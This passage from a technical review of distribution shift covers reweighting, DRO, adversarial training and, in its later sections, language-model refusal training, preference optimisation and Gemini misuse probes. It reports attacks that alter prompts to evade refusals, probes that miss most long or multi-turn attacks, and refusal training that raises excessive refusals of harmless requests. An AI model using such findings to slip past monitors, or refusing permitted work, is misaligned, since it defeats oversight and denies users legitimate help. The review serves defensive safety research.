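The researchers created the last shift artificially by resampling people by age, which changes the inputs. Source accuracy predicts target accuracy well only in the last two rows, where the shift is mainly in the inputs. Developers therefore can't rely on the "accuracy on the line" pattern of Miller and colleagues when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

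Methods that assume a fixed relation between inputs and labels have little to correct in these results. In Puerto Rico, changed inputs account for only about 1 of the 10.3 points, and reweighting by inputs, aligning features and training on perturbed inputs with their original labels all target that part.

DRO that reweights training examples can represent a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because its weights may depend on both. But the DRO methods did well in only three of the seven settings, and their accuracy varied widely with their configuration. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the uncertainty set contains no information about the target. DRO improved notably when they tuned it on target data. The comparison may also understate what DRO can do, because they combined it with a small neural network. The methods for imbalanced data and fairness used boosted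 decision trees, which usually work better on tabular data.

Knowing why the relation changed helped more. A simple search showed that the income model went wrong in Puerto Rico mainly for college-educated people in professions such as business and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from this group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 examples from Puerto Ricans chosen at random. The researchers also suspected that language mattered, and adding English proficiency to the data cut the drop from 10.3 to 2.1 points.

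Liu and colleagues expect the relation between input and label to change less often in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. Medical images are a partial exception, because hospitals can label them differently and a diagnosis may depend on symptoms that the image doesn't show.

### Estimating accuracy without target labels

If developers have only unlabelled target data, they can't compute the split. They can still try to estimate whether the model will fail. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which works as follows:

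1. Record the model's confidence on held-out source examples and measure its error rate there.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals that error rate.
3. Use the share of target examples below the same threshold as the estimated target error.

Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of source images, and 10% of source images have a confidence below 0.7. If 25% of target images fall below 0.7, the estimated target error is 25%. Across image and text datasets with synthetic and natural shifts, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They assume that confidence means about the same thing on source and target images, so they would fail if a scanner made the network confidently wrong.

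Every method must rely on some such assumption. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the target error can be determined only if the source distribution and the unlabelled target data are compatible with just one relation between inputs and labels in the target. If two relations are possible, some classifier has a different error under each, and the unlabelled data can't show which error is correct.

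The earlier pneumonia classifier detects 90% of cases, wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients, and flags 55% of patients at the new hospital. Suppose it flags every hazy X-ray and no others, and 10% of source patients have pneumonia.

- Under label shift, half of the new patients have pneumonia, and the classifier's error is 15%.
- Under covariate shift, a hazy X-ray still means a one-in-three chance of pneumonia, as in the source. About 19% of the new patients then have pneumonia, and the error is 37%.

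Both explanations predict exactly the same unlabelled images. Labels for 100 randomly chosen patients would usually be enough to tell the explanations apart, because the sampling error would be only about 4 or 5 percentage points.

Entropic projection alignment, the reweighting method that Amoukou and colleagues used for adaptation, can also estimate a model's target error. It weights each source example in proportion to exp(ξ · Φ(x)), where Φ(x) is a list of statistics and the algorithm sets ξ so that their weighted average in the source matches their average in the target. The estimate is the model's weighted error on the source examples.

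Matching only the mean can miss a shift that affects a classifier. Source values of −1 and 1 can have the same mean as target values of −2 and 2, but with a threshold at 1.5, both source values fall below it and the target values fall on either side. Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each feature and the model's prediction into ten bins and match the number of examples in each bin.

The estimates were tested on census data from different states and years. Where the shift had raised the average error by 0.24 to 0.34, the estimates were off by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for three other methods. The method also detected 98% of the harmful shifts. It raised no false alarms, but none were possible because every natural shift in the reported ranges was harmful. On artificial shifts in single features, some of them harmless, it detected 77% of the harmful ones and had a false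 alarm rate of 6%.

These results are better than WhyShift's findings would suggest, given that both studies use American census data and the weights can't correct for a changed relation between inputs and outcome. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they use different pairs of places and different error measures. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting methods can't be expected to give accurate estimates unless a single model works well in both source and target.

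The method can also search for the features responsible for a shift. It reweights the source to match the target on different sets of features and picks the smallest set that makes the two distributions nearly as similar as possible. This further assumes that the source and target have the same distribution of everything else, given those features and, if it also shifts, the label.

### Shifts in where the data come from

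Sometimes developers can't predict how the data will change but know which relation in it is unreliable. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies provenance shift, in which the relation between a record's source and its label changes. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network was vulnerable to this because it could recognise the hospital and use that hospital's disease rate in its predictions.

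One of Tan and colleagues' examples is a model that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. The first site selected its training notes to include many such mentions, but in use it sends ordinary notes. Let Z be the site and X′ the parts of a note, such as local abbreviations, that reveal the site but don't depend on the label. Then

P(Y | X′) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | X′)

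Suppose 60% of training notes from the first site mention substance abuse, compared with 10% from the second, and a note's abbreviations indicate with 90% certainty that it came from the first site. Based on the abbreviations alone, the chance of a mention is 55%. If the two sites' rates swap, that chance falls to 15%, but the model still starts from 55%. With equally many notes from each site, the overall rate is 35% before and after the swap, so correcting for overall prevalence wouldn't help.

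Tan and colleagues prove that a model is robust to such changes if its prediction for a note would stay the same had the note come from another site. The proof assumes that the overall rate stays constant and that some conditions on cause and effect hold. In practice, developers can aim for the weaker condition that, among notes with the same label, the model's predictions have the same distribution at every site.

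The toolkit includes 19 training methods, among them group DRO and DANN, and tests them as the relation between a note's source and its label moves further from its training value. Ordinary training was vulnerable to this shift. Removing the correlation from the training data, for example by sampling notes so that the label is equally common at every site, remained a strong baseline. Developers can do this without forecasting the new rates, but they need to know which site each training note came from. If neither the site nor a substitute for it is recorded, they can't identify the shift.

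### If future shifts can't be listed in advance

Sceptics can reply that all this helps only with shifts that someone has anticipated or already observed. By the time developers have labelled data from a new hospital, the model may already have harmed patients there. On this view, a general defence such as adversarial training is safer than a method chosen for a predicted shift, because even a well-informed prediction can be wrong.

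Some of the evidence supports the sceptics. Adding English proficiency to the income model's inputs nearly closed the gap in Puerto Rico but brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where the model had also lost about 10 points. Liu and colleagues found that methods ranked very differently across targets even when the source and the task stayed the same. A diagnosis for one target can therefore mislead developers about another.

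However, this is a weak argument for adversarial training, because choosing a perturbation set also means guessing how future inputs will differ. Li and colleagues point out that reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift can be anything and developers know nothing beyond their training sample. The results on new backgrounds and viewpoints suggest that small pixel changes are often a poor guess. They are a better guess when attackers make small changes to inputs, but then developers already know the kind of shift.

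Developers also don't need a complete list of possible shifts. Stain colours, disease rates and the mix of hospitals change repeatedly, so developers can prepare for these changes without predicting exact values. For the remaining shifts, they can plan to label a random sample of early cases from each new target and split any drop in performance by cause before choosing a remedy. This works only if labels arrive faster than conditions change. Most labels for a model that predicts five-year survival take five years to arrive, so its developers have to rely on assumptions for much longer.

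## What happens when adversarial training is combined with the other methods?

Some systems face attackers and natural shift at the same time. Suppose an insurer uses a neural network to detect pneumonia in X-rays that clinics submit with their claims. The images come from unfamiliar scanners, and a dishonest clinic has a reason to alter them. The insurer needs to know whether the network stays accurate on unaltered images from new clinics, and also its robust accuracy on images from those clinics, which is the share it classifies correctly even after an attack within the perturbation budget.

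Methods designed for natural shift don't make a model robust to attacks. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested CARD-Deck, a system of compressed networks that led a public ranking for corrupted images. It was 83.5% accurate on shifted versions of CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% even without a shift. A network by Kireev and colleagues, who use adversarial training against corruptions instead of attacks, scored 80.3% and 0.1% on the same measures. A system that faces both shift and attacks therefore still needs adversarial training against attacks, with the other methods added to it.

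### Accuracy and robustness under the same shift

OODRobustBench covers 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained. Its shifted score gives half its weight to four natural shifts, such as re-creations of the dataset and artistic renditions, and half to 15 synthetic corruptions. These are three of the results, in per cent:

| Network | Accuracy, source | Accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, source | Robust accuracy, shifted |
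|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fast single-step training | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 |
| ImageNet, most robust | 78.9 | 45.8 | 59.8 | 23.6 |

Images that the network already gets wrong also count as errors under attack, so some of the loss of robust accuracy comes from the loss of ordinary accuracy. For the first network in the table, about 76% of correct answers on source images stay correct under attack, compared with 58% on shifted images. If 76% had stayed correct on shifted images too, robust accuracy under shift would have been about 58% instead of 44.4%. Roughly half of the 26-point drop in robust accuracy therefore comes from lower ordinary accuracy, and the other half from correct answers becoming easier to change by attack.

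Shifted data lowered robust accuracy by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ∞-norm attacks, 20 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against 2-norm attacks and 27 points for ImageNet networks. The paper's main figures for these three groups are 18, 31 and 24 points, because they average these drops with those caused by new kinds of attack on unshifted images, which were 18, 42 and 22 points.

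Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy on source data predicts robust accuracy on shifted data almost linearly, with an R² above 0.9 for most shifts. Ordinary accuracy did not predict robust accuracy under shift on CIFAR-10, so developers who expect attacks should choose between models by robust accuracy.

Extending the fitted lines to perfect robustness on source data gives 66%, 71% and 43% robustness under shift for the three kinds of network. These upper limits are speculative, because no ImageNet network in the study exceeded 60% on source data. The lines also fit poorly for renditions, fog and contrast changes, and the networks that depart from them are mostly the best ones.

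More robust networks lost more percentage points of robust accuracy, which Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. But the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the table kept a larger share of its robust accuracy (63%) than the least robust one (58%).

### Robustness in domains that training never included

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic, concluding in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* that robustness does generalise to unseen domains. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several source domains and tested them on a held-out one. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from images attacked with a budget of 2/255. The table includes OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, and VLCS, which combines four photograph collections.

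| Dataset | Target accuracy, ordinary | Target accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, source | Robust accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 44.1 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. Alhamoud and colleagues count a robust accuracy of 56.7% on PACS as a success because ordinary networks scored below 0.4% in every target. Li and colleagues compare robust accuracy on shifted data with that on source data, and by that standard the same network lost 19 points. Four of the five networks in the table kept between 65% and 80% of their robust accuracy, slightly more than the best CIFAR-10 network in OODRobustBench. The smaller budget and the variety of source domains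 may have helped.

The exception is Terra Incognita, where, at new camera locations, almost all of the robustness disappeared and adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points. Moayeri and colleagues found that some adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds, which might contribute to this.

On the Camelyon17 tumour images, the adversarially trained network lost only 4 points of ordinary accuracy at the new hospital but 22 points of robust accuracy. A developer who checked only unaltered images would have concluded that the network had transferred well, so the insurer has to measure both. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by a moderate 2 points compared with ordinary training. Each update takes about seven passes through the network instead of one, because the attack has five steps and training then uses both the clean and the attacked image.

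Alhamoud and colleagues also tried TRADES, which replaces the loss on attacked images with a penalty for changing the prediction:

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x), f(x + δ))

The second term in the TRADES loss compares the network's predictions on the original and adversarial inputs. TRADES raised robust accuracy on all five targets, for instance from 61.0% to 67.6% on Camelyon17, but lowered ordinary accuracy on four.

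Randomised smoothing, a different defence, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, the method guarantees that no change to the image with a 2-norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. With σ = 0.25, this radius is about 0.5 when p is 98% and 0.25 when p is 84%. The guarantee still holds for each image from a new hospital, but the protected answer may be wrong, and the radius shrinks if a smaller share of the copies gets the most common answer.

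On PACS, the average certified radius fell by only about 6% in unseen domains, while the drop on Camelyon17 was four times as large. Visual similarity between the source and target domains did not predict how much robustness carried over. The certificates used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would be expensive for an insurer with many claims.

### Augmentation inside adversarial training

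For years, data augmentation more complex than simple cropping brought no further benefit to adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, trace this to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through training while it continues to rise on training images. Developers can avoid this decline by stopping training early. Augmentation slowed the decline, but the best robust accuracy it reached was no higher than with early stopping alone.

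The remedy was to average the network's weights over the course of training. After every update, the algorithm moves a second set of weights θ′ slightly towards the current weights θ:

θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

After 1,000 updates, the older weights still account for about 37% of θ′. The developer uses θ′ as the final network, which works much like a vote among recent versions of the model. Averaging helps most when those versions are about equally good and make different mistakes. With simple cropping, later versions get worse and so does the average. CutMix, the image-pasting method, keeps the versions equally robust, so their average can be more robust than any of them.

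On a mid-sized network, CutMix with averaging raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.1 points over cropping with averaging, while mixup gained only 0.9. Four methods that replace or cover patches of the image also raised ordinary accuracy, by 1.5 points on average. The best network reached a robust accuracy of 60.1% at a budget of 8/255, up from about 57%. Augmentation adds little computation, but adversarial training requires a lot. Training the mid-sized network took 2.5 hours on 32 cores of Google's specialised chips, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

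These gains are for unshifted images. In OODRobustBench, which tests robustness under distribution shift, the benefit depends on the augmentation and the network. The table shows gains in robust accuracy over random cropping, in percentage points, for adversarially trained networks. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength.

| Network and augmentation | Gain, source | Gain, shifted |
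|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CutMix | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Wide ResNet, AutoAugment | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Wide ResNet, TrivialAugment | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Vision transformer, CutMix | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Networks trained with AutoAugment also had an unusually large drop in robustness under noise. Averaged over the two architectures, TrivialAugment was the only advanced augmentation that did not reduce effective robustness against attacks on shifted data. Developers therefore shouldn't choose an augmentation based only on its gain on source images.

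### Adding generated images

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training to avoid overfitting, and generative models can supply it. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, combined augmentation with generated images and reached a robust accuracy of 64.2% on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised this to 70.7% with 50 million images from a newer diffusion model. Its ordinary accuracy was 93.3%, 4.5 points above the previous record-holder's.

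The 2023 result briefly led RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks, but later entries have passed it. The network had 267 million parameters and was trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 36 million parameters and 400 passes for the mid-sized network above. But the mid-sized network, with those 400 passes and a million generated images, matched the robust accuracy of earlier work that had used 100 million images.

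In earlier experiments, networks trained only on generated images did poorly on real ones, but here training mixes the two. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a mixture of 30% real and 70% generated images worked best, the same ratio as in the record-setting work. The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so its images add examples from the source distribution but don't extend it. Similarly, a generator trained only on American X-rays would be unlikely to produce images that look like those from a Spanish scanner.

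For one large network in OODRobustBench, generated images raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on source data and from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted data. Extra real images gave almost the same results. The gain of about 7 points under shift is useful, but the higher source robustness predicts nearly all of it, and effective robustness, which measures the remainder, rose by less than half a point.

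### Evening out the weak classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Adversarial training tends to protect distinctive classes well and leave classes that resemble one another, such as cats and dogs, much weaker. Group DRO can reduce the imbalance if each class is treated as a group and the attacked loss replaces the ordinary one:

min over models of max over q of Σ_c q_c · (average over class c of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y))

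Here q_c is the weight of class c. Training follows group DRO, except that the algorithm attacks the images before computing each class's loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that robust accuracy is 70% for lorries and 20% for cats, and reweighting changes these to 60% and 28%. If both classes are equally common, the average falls from 45% to 44%. If 90% of the target images show cats, it rises from 25% to about 31%. The combination can therefore protect against label shift and attacks together if each class looks the same in the target, but it doesn't protect against changes in how the images look, such as those caused by a new scanner.

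Reweighting adds little computation to the attacks, but robust overfitting could undermine it. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO had almost no training error left to correct once a network fitted its training examples. In adversarial training, a weak class can similarly seem robust on training images but be easy to attack on new ones. Developers should use strong regularisation and measure each class's robust accuracy on held-out images. The averages in OODRobustBench don't show whether weak classes lose more robust accuracy than strong ones under natural shift.

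### Treating attacks as domains

A network trained against one kind of attack may fail against another. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treat each kind of attack as a domain and borrow risk extrapolation (REx) from domain generalisation. It minimises

average loss over the attacks + β · variance of the losses across the attacks

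If three attacks produce losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4, the average is 0.8 and the variance is about 0.19. With β = 1, the REx objective is the sum of the two, 0.99. A network with a loss of 0.9 under all three attacks would do better, because its variance is zero and its total is only 0.9. DRO over the same attacks would minimise only the highest loss, while the REx objective also depends on differences among the others.

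The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10. "Any attack" counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every one of a set of norm-limited attacks, including some not used in training. The spatial attack bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values within a norm limit.

| Training | No attack | Any attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack (∞-norm PGD) | 80.8 | 16.9 | 12.1 |
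| Average over several attacks | 80.0 | 14.2 | 4.0 |
| Average with REx | 76.8 | 23.5 | 31.8 |

Training on several attacks without REx made the network less robust than training on one. With REx, the network was more robust than with a single attack, but its accuracy on unattacked images was 4 points lower. REx needs three attacked copies of every image, so generating the attacks takes roughly three times as much computation.

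The case for REx under distribution shift is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only synthetic corruptions, where REx scored 48.2% and training on one attack scored 52.3%. This comparison may reflect unusual training or test settings, because their ordinary network reached only 21.8% on these corruptions, while Kireev and colleagues report 74.5% for a network of the same type.

Li and colleagues tested REx under natural shift, where their network had a robust accuracy of 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for standard adversarial training. They applied REx to a method that merges several attacks into one, and this version had also brought smaller gains in the original experiments. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version than against combining REx with adversarial training in general.

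Robustness to unseen attacks can also improve with little change in robustness on shifted data. In OODRobustBench, a method that rescales features and weights to a fixed length raised robustness to unseen attacks from 27.9% to 46.2%. Robust accuracy on shifted data rose only from 32.1% to 32.5%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at about 85%.

### Carrying robustness to an unlabelled target

If the insurer already has unlabelled X-rays from the new clinics, it can combine adversarial training with domain adaptation. Standard adversarial training can't use these images because its loss requires labels. The second term of the TRADES loss needs no labels because it penalises changes in the model's prediction under attack. Developers can therefore apply the full TRADES loss to source images and the second term alone to target images, alongside any method that improves ordinary accuracy in the target.

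Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because a stable prediction can still be wrong. If a network is 70% accurate on the target domain and 80% of its correct predictions survive an attack, its robust accuracy is 56%. Raising the survival rate to 95% gives 66.5%, and even a rate of 100% would give only 70%. On Terra Incognita, where ordinary accuracy was 27.5%, adaptation would have to improve recognition of the animals before stability could help much.

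Another option is to pseudo-label the target images, as in self-training, and train adversarially on them. Rebuffi and colleagues show that adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled images eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, so the labels don't have to come from people. But those images came from the same large collection as CIFAR-10. At a new clinic, more of the pseudo-labels would be wrong, and adversarial training would make the network keep predicting those wrong labels under attack.

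Ibrahim and colleagues mention earlier work that uses domain adaptation differently, treating clean images as the source and attacked images as the target. This can make a network more robust, but both sets of images come from the same place, so it doesn't address a change of clinic.

The combination requires attacking every target image as well as every source image, which doubles the computation needed for the attacks if the two sets are equally large. The insurer would also have to check where its unlabelled images came from, because a dishonest clinic could submit altered X-rays to influence the adaptation. Networks received no target images in either OODRobustBench or the experiments of Alhamoud and colleagues, so the results show how much robustness a network can lose in a new domain but not how much of it adaptation could restore.

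## Do the same choices arise in language models and their safety classifiers?

Developers of language models also choose between adversarial training, broader data, adaptation and DRO, but the shifts between training and use are different. Users write prompts in wordings and languages that the training data lacked. Some conversations are far longer than any training example. People in another country or a later year may prefer different replies. Developers also update the model itself, which can change the inputs to any safety classifier that uses the model's internal states to detect harmful prompts.

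Most of these changes fit the categories from medical imaging. New wordings, languages and lengths are covariate shift, as long as a harmful request stays harmful however someone phrases it. A change in preferences is concept shift, because the same pair of replies gets a different label. A model update resembles a new scanner because it changes the numbers the classifier receives, while the text, like a patient's anatomy, stays the same.

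### Two errors in adversarial training on fixed prompts

Adversarial training for language models usually aims to make a model refuse harmful requests even when someone alters the prompt to avoid a refusal. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so many methods instead perturb a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. They can then use gradients to search for the worst change δ, much as with pixels.

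Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that training on a fixed set of prompts leaves two errors. The search may miss the worst δ, and the prompts cover only a small part of natural language. A better search would reduce only the first error. A model can therefore withstand an elaborate attack on a training prompt but still comply when someone translates or rewords a request.

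Their method, distributional adversarial training, addresses the second error with generated prompts. Most language models only learn to produce a reply to a prompt. A diffusion language model learns the two jointly, so it can also produce prompts that fit a given reply. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that exposed the model's weaknesses most clearly. They then trained the model to minimise

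average over y and x of max over δ of { log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) } + λ · KL

Here y is a harmful reply from a fixed list, x is a prompt generated for it and r is a refusal. The expression in braces is zero if the model is equally likely to give either reply, and about 2.3 if the harmful one is ten times as likely. The KL term penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary prompts, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Only the number of search steps limits δ, whereas the image experiments set a maximum size for it.

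Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts:

| R_real − R_generated | ≤ 2 · M · d

R_real and R_generated are the average worst-case losses on real and generated prompts, and M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. The distance d measures how much the distributions of real and generated prompts for the same reply differ on average, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. With M = 5 and d = 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 1. With d = 1, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because any two numbers between −5 and 5 differ by at most 10.

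Nobody can measure d for natural language as a whole. Keeping only 16 of every 1,000 prompts also changes their distribution, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the training data. The bound gives a reason to want a better generator, but it doesn't guarantee how a deployed model will perform.

The table shows the percentage of 100 test behaviours for which an attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. One of the five test attacks generates its prompts with the same diffusion method used in training. MixAT is an earlier method that combines two kinds of attack in training.

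| Training | Diffusion attack | Other four attacks, range | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 30–99 | 100 |
| Adversarial, fixed prompts | 88 | 0–13 | 88 |
| MixAT | 77 | 1–4 | 77 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 23 | 4–88 | 88 |
| Distributional adversarial | 32 | 0–8 | 36 |

The main comparison is 36% against 77% for the next-best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, it is 18% against 75%. Almost all of this advantage comes from the diffusion attack, since MixAT does about as well on the other four attacks. This raises the same objection as image augmentations that resembled the test corruptions. The comparison also doesn't test translated prompts separately, although they are one of the paper's motivating examples.

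The results still support both parts of the argument. The model remained vulnerable to other attacks when it was trained on generated prompts without perturbations, and to the diffusion attack when it was trained on perturbations of fixed prompts. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, but the choice of prompts also mattered. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the attack succeeded 61% of the time instead of 22%, though both models answered harmless requests equally often.

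Adversarial training had a drawback here too. It lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score on XSTest, a test for excessive refusals, from 66.0% to 46.4%, whether the training prompts were fixed or generated. The model's general knowledge scores barely changed.

### DRO for preference data

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on preferences. Someone compares two replies to the same prompt, and the model learns to favour the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with a logistic loss:

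ℓ = −log σ(m), m = β · [ log π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺) − log π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻) ]

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a⁺ is the preferred reply and a⁻ is the rejected one. The model gives a reply with probability π now and gave it with probability π₀ before this training, and β is a scaling factor. The margin m is positive if training has made the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

If most of the comparisons used in DPO come from one group of people, the model will mainly fit that group's preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses two forms of DRO to make the model more robust to preferences that differ from those in the training data.

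Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) allows the examples to move. Searching for the worst movement is too expensive for a large model, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation for small movements:

WDPO loss = average of ℓ + ρ · √(average of ‖gradient of ℓ with respect to the example‖²)

With ρ = 0.01, two models with the same average loss of 0.5 but typical gradients of 2 and 10 would score 0.52 and 0.60. The first is better under WDPO because small changes to its examples change its loss less.

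Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO) leaves the examples alone and reweights them:

KLDPO loss = Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ, with rᵢ proportional to exp((ℓᵢ − average loss)/γ)

A comparison with a loss of 0.7 gets 1.35 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.4 when γ = 1, and 20 times the weight when γ = 0.1. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.005 or 0.01 for their larger models, so the formula puts almost all the weight on the hardest comparisons. If annotators mislabelled those, KLDPO would have the same trouble with outliers as the linear models that Hu, Niu and colleagues tested in 2016.

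In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that shifted step by step towards anger. DPO did best near the training preferences and got much worse as the evaluation preferences moved away from them, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In the second experiment, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of quality scores such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation scores, including three that were not used in training.

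In both experiments the preferences came from reward models, which are networks that score replies, rather than from people. Mixing two scores in new proportions is a simple kind of shift, but users in another country may care about something that neither score measures.

A third experiment used a public leaderboard of general skills. On Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO with γ = 0.01 scored higher than DPO on following instructions (75% against 62%) and mathematics (22% against 3%), but lower on multi-step reasoning (36% against 44%). In a later paper, *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), ordinary DPO on the same base model reached 75.4% for instructions and 19.5% for mathematics. The two teams trained on different data, so this isn't an exact replication, but much of KLDPO's apparent advantage may come from a weak baseline. The early results for group DRO on image data had the same problem.

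Robustness may also require more data. For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) with n comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons rather than four times as many. They don't know whether a better proof would close the gap.

### Separating shifts in groups, prompts and preferences

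A single uncertainty set around the preference data does not distinguish between different kinds of change. The mix of users might change, each group might start asking about new things, or people might judge the same replies differently. Jian and Yang's three-level method, tri-level preference optimisation (TPO), sets a separate limit on each of these shifts.

At the preference level, TPO assumes that up to a share ρ of the labels could be reversed. Reversing a label changes the logistic loss by exactly m, so a worst-case adversary does it only where m is positive. The loss becomes

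ℓ + ρ · max(m, 0)

Increasing m always lowers the DPO loss, whereas the TPO loss has its minimum at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), for ρ below one half. With ρ = 5%, this margin is 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the preferred reply. Minimising the TPO loss therefore does not push the model's confidence above the assumed reliability of the labels.

At the prompt level, TPO searches for a change to the prompt's embedding that raises this loss, while penalising the size of the change, as Sinha and colleagues do for images. At the group level, it applies group DRO but limits how far the mix of groups may depart from the training proportions.

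Jian and Yang built a test in which all three things change. They clustered the data into six groups and changed the groups' proportions, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and mixed two reward functions differently. The table shows the percentage of reply pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, ranked correctly under the combined shift.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
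| DPO | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, group level only | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, preference level only | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompt level only | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, all levels | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Most of the gain comes from the prompt level. Reweighting the groups did slightly worse than plain DPO, perhaps because clusters found by an algorithm may not match the groups on which a model fails. The full method was also about as accurate as DPO on unshifted data, at 87.0% compared with 86.9%.

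In the same experiments, WDPO beat DPO under every shift on the Qwen model, but scored below DPO on nine of ten measures on Llama 3.2 1B. Jian and Yang report the best average accuracy for TPO on both models. Because the shifts are simulated and the models have at most a billion parameters, these margins are weaker support for separating the levels than the reasoning behind it.

### Probes that fail on long inputs

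Refusal training is not reliable enough on its own, so developers also monitor requests. Checking every prompt with a second language model can double the computation required. A probe needs much less because it is a small classifier that reads internal states the main model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

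They made the test data differ from the training data on purpose. These are the main splits, where "multi-turn" means a conversation with several messages:

| Type of input | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions, short or multi-turn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
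| Long inputs, harmless or harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Prompts altered to evade safeguards | No | No | Yes |

The training and test prompts differ even where the type of input is the same. For example, the short harmless prompts in training include traffic from one Google product, while those in the test come from another.

The harmless security questions, such as those about a famous data breach, are "hard negatives" that superficially resemble attacks. They serve the same purpose as a contrast set, which pairs similar examples with different labels. A detector for robot failures could also be trained on such pairs. If one example showed a cup held firmly and the other showed it slipping in the same kitchen, the kitchen would not help predict the label.

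Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
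| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
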